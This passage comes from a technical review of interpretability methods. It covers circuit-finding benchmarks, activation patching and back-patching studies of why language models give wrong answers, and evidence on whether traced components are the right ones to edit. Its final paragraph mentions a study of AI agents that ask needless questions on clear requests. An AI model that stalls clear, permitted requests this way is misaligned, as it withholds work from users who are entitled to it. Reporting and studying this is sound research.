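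Learned features have not clearly done better. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested whether methods could find where a model stores a known variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For easy science questions in Gemma 2, swapping the located units had the expected effect 54% of the time with autoencoder features, 63% with plain entries of the activation, and 76% with directions trained for the purpose. The benchmark calls the plain entries neurons, but most are entries of the residual stream, so this result is weak evidence about the MLP neurons in the current dispute.

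These numbers measure different things. Preserving all of a large model's predictions may take hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, while a couple of hundred may account for the choice between "is" and "are" on matched prompts. Debugging one wrong answer is more like the second task. I would start with neurons, since their sum is exact, and use features where their labels suggest a hypothesis. Starting with neurons is also becoming easier, as Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announces pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

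Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Switching from features to neurons also wouldn't explain why a head attended to the wrong word, because Arora and colleagues' scoring method holds attention weights fixed, as circuit-tracer does.

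### Networks with known circuits

In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true circuit, so a search may return a convincing but incorrect one. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks with a planted algorithm. Tracr, a compiler released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights that carry it out, with each step at a known place in the network. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks. InterpBench, from 2024, instead provides networks trained so that chosen components carry out the algorithm and the others have no effect on the answer.

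*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, includes a network of this kind, trained to complete sentences like those about Mary and John. A search method scores every edge, and the benchmark calculates the chance that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The benchmark also includes four ordinary language models and four kinds of task: the sentences with names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The true circuits of these models are unknown, so the benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1 for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The score is the average distance, weighted by circuit size, and 0 is best.

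| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
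| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the ordinary models, but slightly worse than plain edge attribution on the known circuit. Exact patching, which the other methods approximate, did worse than guessing on that circuit. The benchmark's developers suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They add that testing edges separately can poorly predict the effect of changing many together. Whole components score badly partly because including one counts as including all its outgoing edges.

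The score also gives little weight to small circuits, which are what an engineer usually wants. Circuits with at most a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of the range that the score averages over, so a method can score well without finding a good small circuit. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP, the scoring method behind their neuron circuits, is the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones when it calculates gradients, and needs only one backward pass.

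These scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would explain a wrong answer. The part of *MIB* that looks for stored variables excludes every example that the model got wrong. *MIB* mentions explaining failures as a possible extension.

### When several circuits fit

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. The example with A and B has two equally good circuits, and real models can contain similar cases. In Pythia-410M, Li and colleagues traced the effect of the numbers of Bs and Cs to a single head when all the Bs came first. A simpler method, also limited to one head, apparently chose a different one. Ablating the simpler method's head removed 92.0% of the effect, compared with 90.6% for the other head, but patching it scored 0.960, compared with 0.974, so neither was clearly better. This could happen if one head passes its result to the other.

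Repeating a search on different prompts can also change the result. Li and colleagues ran their search five times on randomly ordered symbols and reported the selected heads for three runs. The two least similar sets shared five of the nine heads that appeared in either. This is moderate agreement, and the sets may differ mainly in their less important heads.

The choice of answer words mattered more. The researchers selected heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then tested them with other pairs. With "yes" and "no", ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect, nearly as much as the 81% for heads selected for that pair. With "cat" and "dog", it removed 38%, compared with 64% for newly selected heads, and the two sets of heads had little overlap. Only 6% of 1,024 combinations of answer pair and symbol order met the researchers' standards for both ablation and patching. Minor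 changes to the prompt's wording mattered much less.

The result also depends on the values an engineer uses to replace the rest of the network. In *MIB*, edge attribution on GPT-2 small scored 0.03 with values from a matched prompt and 0.29 with averages. The benchmark's test also uses matched prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. An engineer who finds a circuit for the misreading of "bank" should therefore report the prompts, answer words and replacement values that produced it, and test it on fishing sentences not used in the search.

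### Removing and restoring the same heads

Ablation alone can make a set of heads look important because removing them disrupts the model. Patching alone can change the answer through heads that the behaviour doesn't normally depend on. The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues requires the same set to pass both tests. If Δ is the normal difference between the model's outputs on the two kinds of prompt, the scores are

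removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change caused by patching| / |Δ|

The researchers calculate recovery in both directions, copying average activations from prompts with many Bs into prompts with few, and the reverse. Unlike the usual recovery score, this one falls when a patch changes the output by more than Δ. If Δ is 2 and patching changes the output by 1.9, recovery is 0.95. If patching changes it by 3.5, the usual score rises to 1.75, but this one falls to 0.25.

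The method first ranks all 384 heads in the model by how much their direct contributions to the answer differ between the two kinds of prompt. It tests the most promising ones individually, then builds a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the average of removal and recovery. Because it tests each candidate together with the heads already in the set, it can account for some interactions that a ranking of single heads would miss. It stops when removal reaches 0.85 and recovery reaches 0.70, or when the set contains 12 heads.

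The selected heads met both standards in three of the four symbol orders, but fell short on removal when all the Cs came first. With the symbols alternating, three heads gave a removal score of 0.92 and a recovery score of 0.91, while random heads from the same layers scored about 0.06 and 0.05. With the Bs first, the single selected head accounted for most of the effect, but that effect was only 0.24 logits, compared with 2 to 3 logits when the Cs came first or the order was random.

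Averaging the two directions can hide a patch that works in only one of them, so Li and colleagues also report each direction separately. In the three orders where their method and the simpler one differed overall, the heads chosen for both tests scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher on recovery but 0.02 to 0.05 lower on removal than the simpler method's heads. An engineer who needs heads that can carry a correction might accept that trade-off.

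All these interventions change what the heads write at the final position of the prompt while the rest of the model keeps working, so they don't show that the selected heads could do the task alone. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers changed the same heads at the positions of the symbols. In the fishing example, heads that pass these tests at the end of the question may only carry a misreading that arose earlier, so the engineer would have to repeat the search at "bank".

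## Wrong answers traced to particular layers

Most of the searches described so far started from prompts that the model answers correctly. A smaller group of studies started from wrong answers and looked for the layers where the computation goes wrong. Several of them conclude that the model computes the right information, but too late for other parts of the computation to use it.

### The misreading of "bank"

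In the fishing example, Lepori and colleagues paired the question about a financial institution with "Is it a geographical feature?", for which the right answer is "yes". The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing scores 25% and always answering "yes" scores 0%.

Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, did about as well as possible on the plain sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers inserted up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, called distractors. For their experiments on ambiguous words, they used 120 question pairs with three distractors, two before the sentence about the fishing rod and one after it. Gemma got half of these pairs right, so an intervention could noticeably raise or lower its accuracy. They also tested prompts that rename a country's capital city and prompts that state the gender of someone in a stereotyped profession.

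They hypothesize that two processes compete, one carrying context from "fishing" to "bank" and the other carrying information from "bank" to the question. If information from "bank" moves to the question at layer 12 but the river sense only reaches "bank" at layer 18, the model answers using information that lacks the river sense. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first.

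If this is right, there should be a point in the network after which the context no longer affects the answer. Attention from the question to the ambiguous word was strongest in the middle layers. The researchers also applied the logit lens to the last token of each question and compared the questions Gemma answered correctly with those it got wrong. The two groups had about the same average logit difference until the middle of the network and separated at around layer 20. The readout favoured "no" in the first half of the network and "yes" in the second, whatever the right answer, so comparing the groups was more informative than looking at the readout for any one question.

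They then removed attention to chosen tokens in blocks of five layers, setting those attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Accuracy fell when they cut off the fishing sentence and rose when they cut off the distractors, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. This is causal evidence that the context has had its effect by about the middle of the network. But they cut these tokens off from all the other tokens in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the question gets the context through "bank", as the hypothesis requires, or directly from "fishing".

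*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar limit by swapping activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus, an open language model. At layers 2 to 12, copying the fine-tuned model's activations at a text's tokens into the base model accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference between the two models. From layer 14 onwards, swapping these activations in either direction had no effect.

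Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out which meaning the ambiguous word's vector encoded at each layer. In a sentence about a water source, Patchscopes decoded Gemma's vector for "spring" as the Spring Framework, a programming tool, at layer 0, as the season at layer 6, and as a source of water at layer 8. With distractors, the right meaning appeared at later layers. In the questions that Gemma got wrong, the right meaning was also less likely to appear at any layer, so in some failures it may never have appeared.

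The most direct tests replaced the vector at the ambiguous word:

- Cross-patching is ordinary activation patching at "bank", with the prompt without distractors as the clean run.
- Back-patching saves the stream at "bank" after a later layer, then runs the same prompt again with that vector in an earlier layer.
- Frozen back-patching also writes the saved vector into every layer between the two, so "bank" gets no extra processing on the way.

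All three raised accuracy on all three kinds of prompt, and Llama 2 13B gave similar results. The frozen version did worse for patches into layers 2 and 4 but otherwise did about as well as the ordinary one, which suggests that the model benefits from having the resolved word earlier, not from processing it for longer.

Back-patching improved accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30 percentage points, but only when the researchers searched for the best pair of layers separately for each question pair. No single pair of layers achieved this across all the questions, though many gave modest gains. Copying late vectors into the earliest layers often lowered accuracy. To check whether the search alone could explain the improvement, the researchers tried adding random noise instead, about 200 times per question pair, and this helped only slightly. But the noise typically changed each number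 in a vector by about 1% or 5%, far less than replacing an early vector with a late one does. Substituting a vector from an unrelated sentence would have been a stricter control.

Cross-patching gives the best evidence of a cause. It changes the vector at one word, and the same patch has to fix both a question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", so a patch that only makes one answer more likely can't succeed. Where it works, the fault probably lies in what the model had stored at "bank", although the experiment doesn't show how the distractors produced it. Lepori and colleagues don't offer any of these patches as a practical repair, because the user would have to know in advance which word and layers to patch.

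### Facts looked up too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, invented back-patching to study questions that combine two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which is needed for the answer but not mentioned in the prompt. The researchers' failed cases were questions where the model got each fact right separately but got the combination wrong.

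Patchscopes could often decode the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in the early layers. The final answer usually became readable later, at the end of the prompt, in the middle to upper layers. This order suggests a reason for the failures. Suppose the model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12. By then, layer 10 has already run, so the model can't use it to retrieve the spouse. If back-patching puts the vector saved after layer 15 into layer 5 of a second run, layer 10 receives a vector in which Lennon is already identified and may then retrieve the fact.

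The table shows the results for wrong answers, and the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable, right answers | Bridge entity readable, wrong answers | Repaired by patching at "Imagine" | Repaired by patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
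| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

A wrong answer counts as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right one. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. Accidental repairs may be much rarer than this, because a specific name like Yoko Ono is harder to hit by accident than "yes" or "no", and neighbouring pairs tend to succeed or fail together. But Biran and colleagues report no control with random or mismatched vectors, so the repair rates alone can't show how many repairs were accidental. They also report that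 accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the model already answered correctly. That figure also requires only one successful pair per question, so it doesn't mean that a fixed pair of layers would leave those answers intact.

The timing data support the explanation only weakly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases, but the delay exceeded two layers only in the Llama 3 models. In Pythia 6.9B, which has the highest repair rate in the table, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed cases. Something other than a delay in identifying Lennon must account for many of that model's repairs.

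*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) adds the missing control. The researchers replaced the last token's vector in two-fact questions with one from a later layer, taken either from the same prompt or, as the control, from another prompt with a different answer. They tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retested the two best. Copying layer 16 into layer 13 gave the right answer on 36.7% of questions, compared with 29.0% for the control. Copying layer 19 into layer 10 gave 33.3%, compared with 31.9%.

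In a second run, with 420 questions, the ranking reversed. Copying layer 19 into layer 10 beat the control by 8.8 points, and copying layer 16 into layer 13 beat it by only 2.8. In a third run, copying layer 16 into layer 13 was again about 8 points ahead, and copying layer 19 into layer 10 had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that back-patching effects of this size do not reliably show where a model looks up the second fact. Copying layer 16 into layer 13 did beat the control every time, so there may be a small real effect. But accuracy with an unrelated prompt's vector was never more than 9 points lower, which is a reason to be cautious about repair rates that lack this comparison.

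Biran and colleagues don't recommend back-patching for answering questions. They expect that asking the model to write out its intermediate steps would work far better.

### Pictures that become words too late

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which a language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. Such models often do worse on a picture than on text with the same information. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the reason in three models, using five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list of their names.

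The circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their components on average. The researchers exchanged parts of the circuits between versions. Exchanging the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, did little harm, but exchanging those that process the picture or the list was as damaging as using random components. The difference between the versions therefore lies mainly in how the model processes the picture. The vectors at the picture's positions gradually became more similar to those for the matching words, but mostly in later layers, after the model had passed information from the picture to the question.

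Nikankin and colleagues therefore back-patched all the picture's positions at once, copying one, three or five adjacent layers. They tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and kept the best. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. Three of the tasks show how much the gains varied:

| Task | Model | Text | Pictures | Gain from back-patching, in points |
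|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of coloured objects | Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.8% | 74.2% | 0.6 |
| | Pixtral 12B | 77.4% | 80.6% | 4.0 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 76.1% | 46.0% | 1.5 |
| Facts about a person or landmark | Qwen2-VL 7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 |
| | Pixtral 12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 |
| Mood of a scene | Qwen2-VL 7B | 97.4% | 92.6% | 2.1 |
| | Pixtral 12B | 98.3% | 69.7% | 17.8 |
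| | Gemma 3 12B | 98.7% | 92.6% | 5.5 |

Pixtral's gain on the mood task is by far the largest in the table. Without it, the other 14 combinations of model and task gained an average of about 3.7 points. On the colour task, back-patching closed only a twentieth of Gemma's 30-point gap, so either late processing of the picture explains little of that failure or back-patching corrects it poorly. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points, from starting accuracies of 62% to 66%.

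To test whether the gains came from making information available earlier or from extra processing, the researchers also back-patched the text versions. These gained less than the picture versions in about 79% of comparisons. But the control is weak on the mood task, because text accuracy was already above 97% and had almost no room to improve. On facts, where there was room, the text versions of Qwen and Gemma gained more than the picture versions in over half of the comparisons.

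Nikankin and colleagues repeated the procedure up to ten times with the best layers. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one of the 15 combinations of model and task, which suggests that pictures don't simply need more processing. The team suspects that each round moves the vectors further from anything the model learned to handle. Grant and colleagues found the same problem with other kinds of patches.

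In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall by showing vision-language models a picture of, say, a glacier in Argentina and asking which country it is in. They discarded every picture that the model couldn't identify, so failure to recognise the subject can't explain the errors. Of the 14 models, 11 did worse with the picture than with the name in text. The worst, LLaVA-MORE-8B, scored 23%, while the language model it was built from scored 41%.

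Attribution patching suggested why some models did worse when the subject was shown in a picture than when the text named it. When the text gives the name, the language models rely partly on early MLP blocks at the name's tokens. Three LLaVA models that did badly on pictures made no noticeable use of these blocks for pictures, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or nothing, did use them. Consistent with this, linear probes could identify the subject from the start in Gemma and Qwen, but not reliably before the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models. But the probes read the question's tokens, so they show when the subject's identity reached the question, not when it formed at the picture's own positions.

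The researchers then copied the outputs of the early MLP blocks from each original language model, which had been given the name, into the corresponding LLaVA model. For each model, they used 100 questions that LLaVA got wrong and the original model got right.

| Patch | Wrong answers corrected, on average |
|---|---|
| Early MLP outputs from the language model, at a chosen position | 35% |
| The same outputs, at a random position | 16% |
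| Back-patching within LLaVA | 13% |

The comparison somewhat favours the first method, because the researchers chose the position by calculating where the patch would push LLaVA most towards the language model's answer, and they reported the best range of layers. The copied outputs may also contain the fact itself, such as "Argentina", in which case the patch supplies the result of the lookup without showing why LLaVA failed to perform it. Back-patching tests more directly whether LLaVA could have used its own early layers if it had recognised the picture sooner, but it did no better than copying to a random position.

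A test without patching supports the explanation more strongly. Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture and name its subject before answering. The name then enters the network as text, and the early layers can use it as usual. Pixtral 12B's score rose from 36% to 48% on pictures but only from 41% to 45% on text, so the gap disappeared. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, while its language model gained one point. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which the researchers attribute to less orderly answers. The prompt also asked for background knowledge, but that should have helped the text versions about as much.

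Late recognition is a likely cause of the LLaVA models' errors, given the comparison between models, the probes and the effect of naming the subject. Few of these studies use so many kinds of evidence.

### The same gains without a fixed order

The explanation in *Hopping Too Late* assumes that a model works through a question in order, finding Lennon first and then the spouse. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on questions that combine up to four facts. It used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, on questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

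On four-fact questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's last token only at layer 5.6. A model that strictly needed each entity to find the next could not produce them in this order. Among questions where both were readable, the final answer came first in 37% of two-fact questions, 46% of three-fact questions and 70% of four-fact questions.

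On two-fact questions, the kind Biran and colleagues studied, Llama 3's averages followed the expected order. The bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity also became readable before the final answer on average, regardless of the number of facts.

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP blocks retrieve many related entities at once, including likely final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. A question that mentions a spouse and a famous song might bring up Yoko Ono before the model has identified John Lennon as the performer. On this view, back-patching works because a late vector already contains some trace of the answer, and putting it into an early layer strengthens that trace, whether or not the model identified Lennon too late. Failures would occur when the model retrieves the answer too weakly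 or doesn't select it. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the later entities were less often readable in questions that the models got wrong.

This account fits the gains from back-patching, but Liu and colleagues ran no back-patching experiments of their own. Their evidence also depends heavily on Patchscopes readings of early layers. Many answers are countries or cities, which a model may generate from a nearly uninformative vector. The researchers filtered out descriptions unlike the question, but this can't remove every lucky guess. When they corrupted activations to see which ones mattered, early layers at the last tokens had a strong effect in GPT-J but a much weaker one in Llama 3, so Llama 3 seemed to depend less on the early answers even though they were clearest there.

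Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by back-patching vectors that Patchscopes describes as John Lennon but never as Yoko Ono. If these repair as many answers as vectors that already contain both names, the problem is probably that the bridge entity arrives late. Until someone runs this experiment, a successful back-patch shows that a later layer held useful information, but not which step failed.

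### Readable answers that patching does not restore

All these explanations assume that the information visible in the middle of the network matters for the answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) questions this assumption using errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B made on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Zhang applied the logit lens at the last token and counted the right answer as encoded if it was the top token in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this measure, LLaVA encoded the right answer in 74.5% of its errors, Qwen in 91.0% and InternVL3 in 68.5%.

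These figures are less impressive than they look, because there are only two possible answers. LLaVA encoded the right answer in all 148 errors where that answer was "yes", but in almost none of the 52 where it was "no". A readout that leans towards "yes" in the middle layers regardless of the picture would produce the same result. Zhang reports a similar split in the other models, although the error counts by category suggest it is less sharp.

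Zhang then patched the residual stream at these layers with activations from pictures that the model had judged correctly. The patch flipped none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer does not drive the model's output.

The choice of pictures limits this conclusion. To avoid simply copying in the right answer, Zhang took activations only from pictures whose correct answer was the opposite. For example, if LLaVA wrongly says there is no chair in a picture, the patch comes from a picture where the model correctly said "no". Both runs produce "no" on their own, so it is not surprising that combining them didn't produce "yes".

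*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how audio-language models remember sounds over several turns of conversation, made the opposite choice. It patched the last token of failed runs with vectors from successful runs that had the same answer. Patching the middle to upper layers corrected many failures, but patching eight layers below the one where a probe worked best raised accuracy by at most 7 points. The objection here is the reverse, since a late vector from a run with the same answer may just carry that answer across. Cross-patching at "bank" is less open to either objection because the vector comes from the same sentence without distractors, and one patch has to produce both a "yes" and a "no".

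Head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3 was an exception to Zhang's negative result. Patching it flipped 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample, while patching a neighbouring head flipped none. But replacing head 2's output with random numbers of the same size flipped 7 of 50, and replacing it with zeros flipped 5, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the head rather than from what the patch contains. The head's output doesn't directly favour "yes" or "no", and the head gives 96% of its attention to its own position. Zhang calls the head causal but doesn't assign it a specific role.

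Zhang also tried adding the middle-layer readout to LLaVA's final logits. This corrected 122 of the 142 errors (85.9%) in which the model had encoded the right answer but not given it. Zhang takes this as evidence that the category is real. But the change also corrected 6 of the 7 wrong "no" answers where the right answer had not been readable, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. Adding a constant to the score for "yes" could have had the same effect. Zhang notes that applying this kind of intervention to the whole benchmark does not raise overall accuracy, which would be expected if it also turned correct "no" answers into wrong ones.

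A patch at one layer can also change the output without showing that the failure began there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, which it sometimes uses anyway. The researchers patched the residual stream from a run without the instruction into a run with the instruction, one layer at a time, at the position where the model predicts its next word. Patching any layer up to layer 17 changed nothing. When the model had avoided the word, patching the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. When the model had used the word, patching layer 24 lowered its probability by 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely.

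The reversal is good evidence that an instruction can backfire, but the layer numbers are weaker evidence of where this happens. Patching a late layer at the final position changes the output no matter where the difference arose, and the researchers note that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. Patching the tokens of the instruction, as Lepori and colleagues did with "bank", would better show where the model begins to favour the word it was told to avoid.

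## Whether the located component is the one to repair

An engineer who has traced a failure to one layer will usually want to edit that layer. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way when they designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a single fact in a model's weights. Causal tracing had pointed to early and middle MLP blocks, so ROME edits the second matrix of one such block. It treats the matrix as a memory that receives a subject, such as "Paris", and returns what the model has stored about it. ROME then changes the matrix so that the same subject leads to a new answer.

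### Tracing as a guide to editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and recorded how much of the right answer's probability came back. Separately, they used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, at layer 6 (its default in GPT-J) and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. They scored each edit as

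rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A rise from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Edits did not work better at layers with a larger tracing effect, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had placed a particular fact added almost nothing to knowing which layer was edited.

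ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But the high scores are still evidence against the assumption that the located component is the one to repair, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20 and edits at other layers still changed them. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for scores that measure whether an edit carries over to rephrased prompts and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged.

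Hase and colleagues also tested other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, in case replacing a fact was the wrong task for tracing to predict. The task most like tracing was to make the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Even on the task most like tracing, an engineer would have done better by always editing an early-to-middle layer than by following the tracing results.

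Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream. They find this puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing effects are large, than at other tokens. All 652 facts were correct to begin with, so these edits inserted errors and repaired none.

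Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made a similar comparison in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. Park and Jo located facts by causal tracing, by multiplying activations by gradients, and by zeroing the MLP blocks in ten adjacent layers. They also tried edits at each range of four layers. The table gives the rank correlations across layers.

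| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and zeroing MLP blocks | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The three methods agreed even more closely in Dream than in LLaDA, but tracing was a much poorer guide to where edits would work in Dream. Tracing effects were strong in the early-to-middle layers of both models, and editing layers 4–7 gave the best overall results in both. Tracing effects correlated poorly with editing success in Dream because edits also worked in later layers, where tracing effects were weak. An engineer who relied on tracing would have found a good layer to edit but wrongly ruled out others.

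Tracing identified the wrong token to edit in one smaller model, DiffuGPT. The tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token of the subject.

### One behaviour, many places to change it

A successful edit can be weak evidence that the researcher found the right component, although it is often offered as proof. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each. This made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no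 noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with trained ones to find the best possible edit at each location. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit was about as effective as fine-tuning with no restriction on heads. At 16 random heads, it was often just as effective. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, though none had high probe accuracy. The selected heads had probably looked special in the first test because the probes and the fixed vectors came from the same activations.

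These edits had more freedom than the phrase "a single head" suggests, because each one writes to the residual stream through the chosen head but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The experiment therefore shows that an engineer can control truthfulness through many different heads, but it doesn't show that each of those heads carries information about truth.

This is less surprising given that components add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose the logit difference on the fishing prompt is −1, and an edit adds 2 in favour of "no", so the model now answers correctly. Almost any component that writes to the stream could supply the 2, so the repair doesn't identify the component that caused the error. The edit may also cause errors on other prompts. If the prompt mentions a mortgage, the right answer is "yes", and a difference of −1.5 is correct. The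 same edit raises it to +0.5, and the model wrongly answers "no". Humbatova and colleagues found a similar problem in training programs, where dozens of different changes could repair the same fault.

### Where an answer appears and where it is decided

When asked to list the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, can get most of the first 47 right and then write "Volans" for the other 41. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, looked for the cause of such loops. In one run that had become stuck on "Scorpius", the model gave the word's first token, "Scor", a probability of 0.99997. The researchers zeroed the attention and MLP outputs of each layer in turn. Only three changes mattered:

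- Zeroing the MLP block in layer 13 lowered the probability to 0.017.
- Zeroing attention in layer 14 lowered it almost to zero.
- Zeroing the MLP block in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002.

Editing these layers did not stop the loops. Removing the layer 15 neurons that most favoured the repeated word was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation. The researchers then tried edits at every layer from 8 to 20 and counted loops in complete answers. Layer 10 was the only one where changing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output there removed all 13 loops from a set of 128 answers. The final version reverses that neuron at 80% strength and triples the output of another in layer 12, which lowered benchmark scores less than the full reversal did.

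The ablation test could hardly have found the neuron in layer 10, because zeroing that neuron at the position of the loop changes the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues think that the neuron's small effect in favour of the repeated word accumulates over hundreds of tokens. By the time the loop is established, layers 13–15 may only be producing a word that the preceding text has already determined. Ablation at one position measures what produces the next token, whereas an edit to the weights affects every token, including those written before the loop began.

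In two larger Gemma 4 models, E4B and 31B, ablation identified the layer that the researchers eventually edited (18 and 36, respectively). But when they repeated the ablation on six looping runs of each model, the layer with the strongest effect was never the edited one. Neuron rankings from different runs of the same prompt also had an average correlation of only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. The researchers therefore used these rankings only to suggest candidates and chose the edits by generating full answers.

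### Edits that apply to every input

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested repairs on AI agents that ask needless questions. Such repairs can also suppress useful questions. Each agent saw three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now". It should have acted if only one draft was addressed to Sam and asked if the request was ambiguous. Five models, each from a different family, sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, which made a comparison possible.

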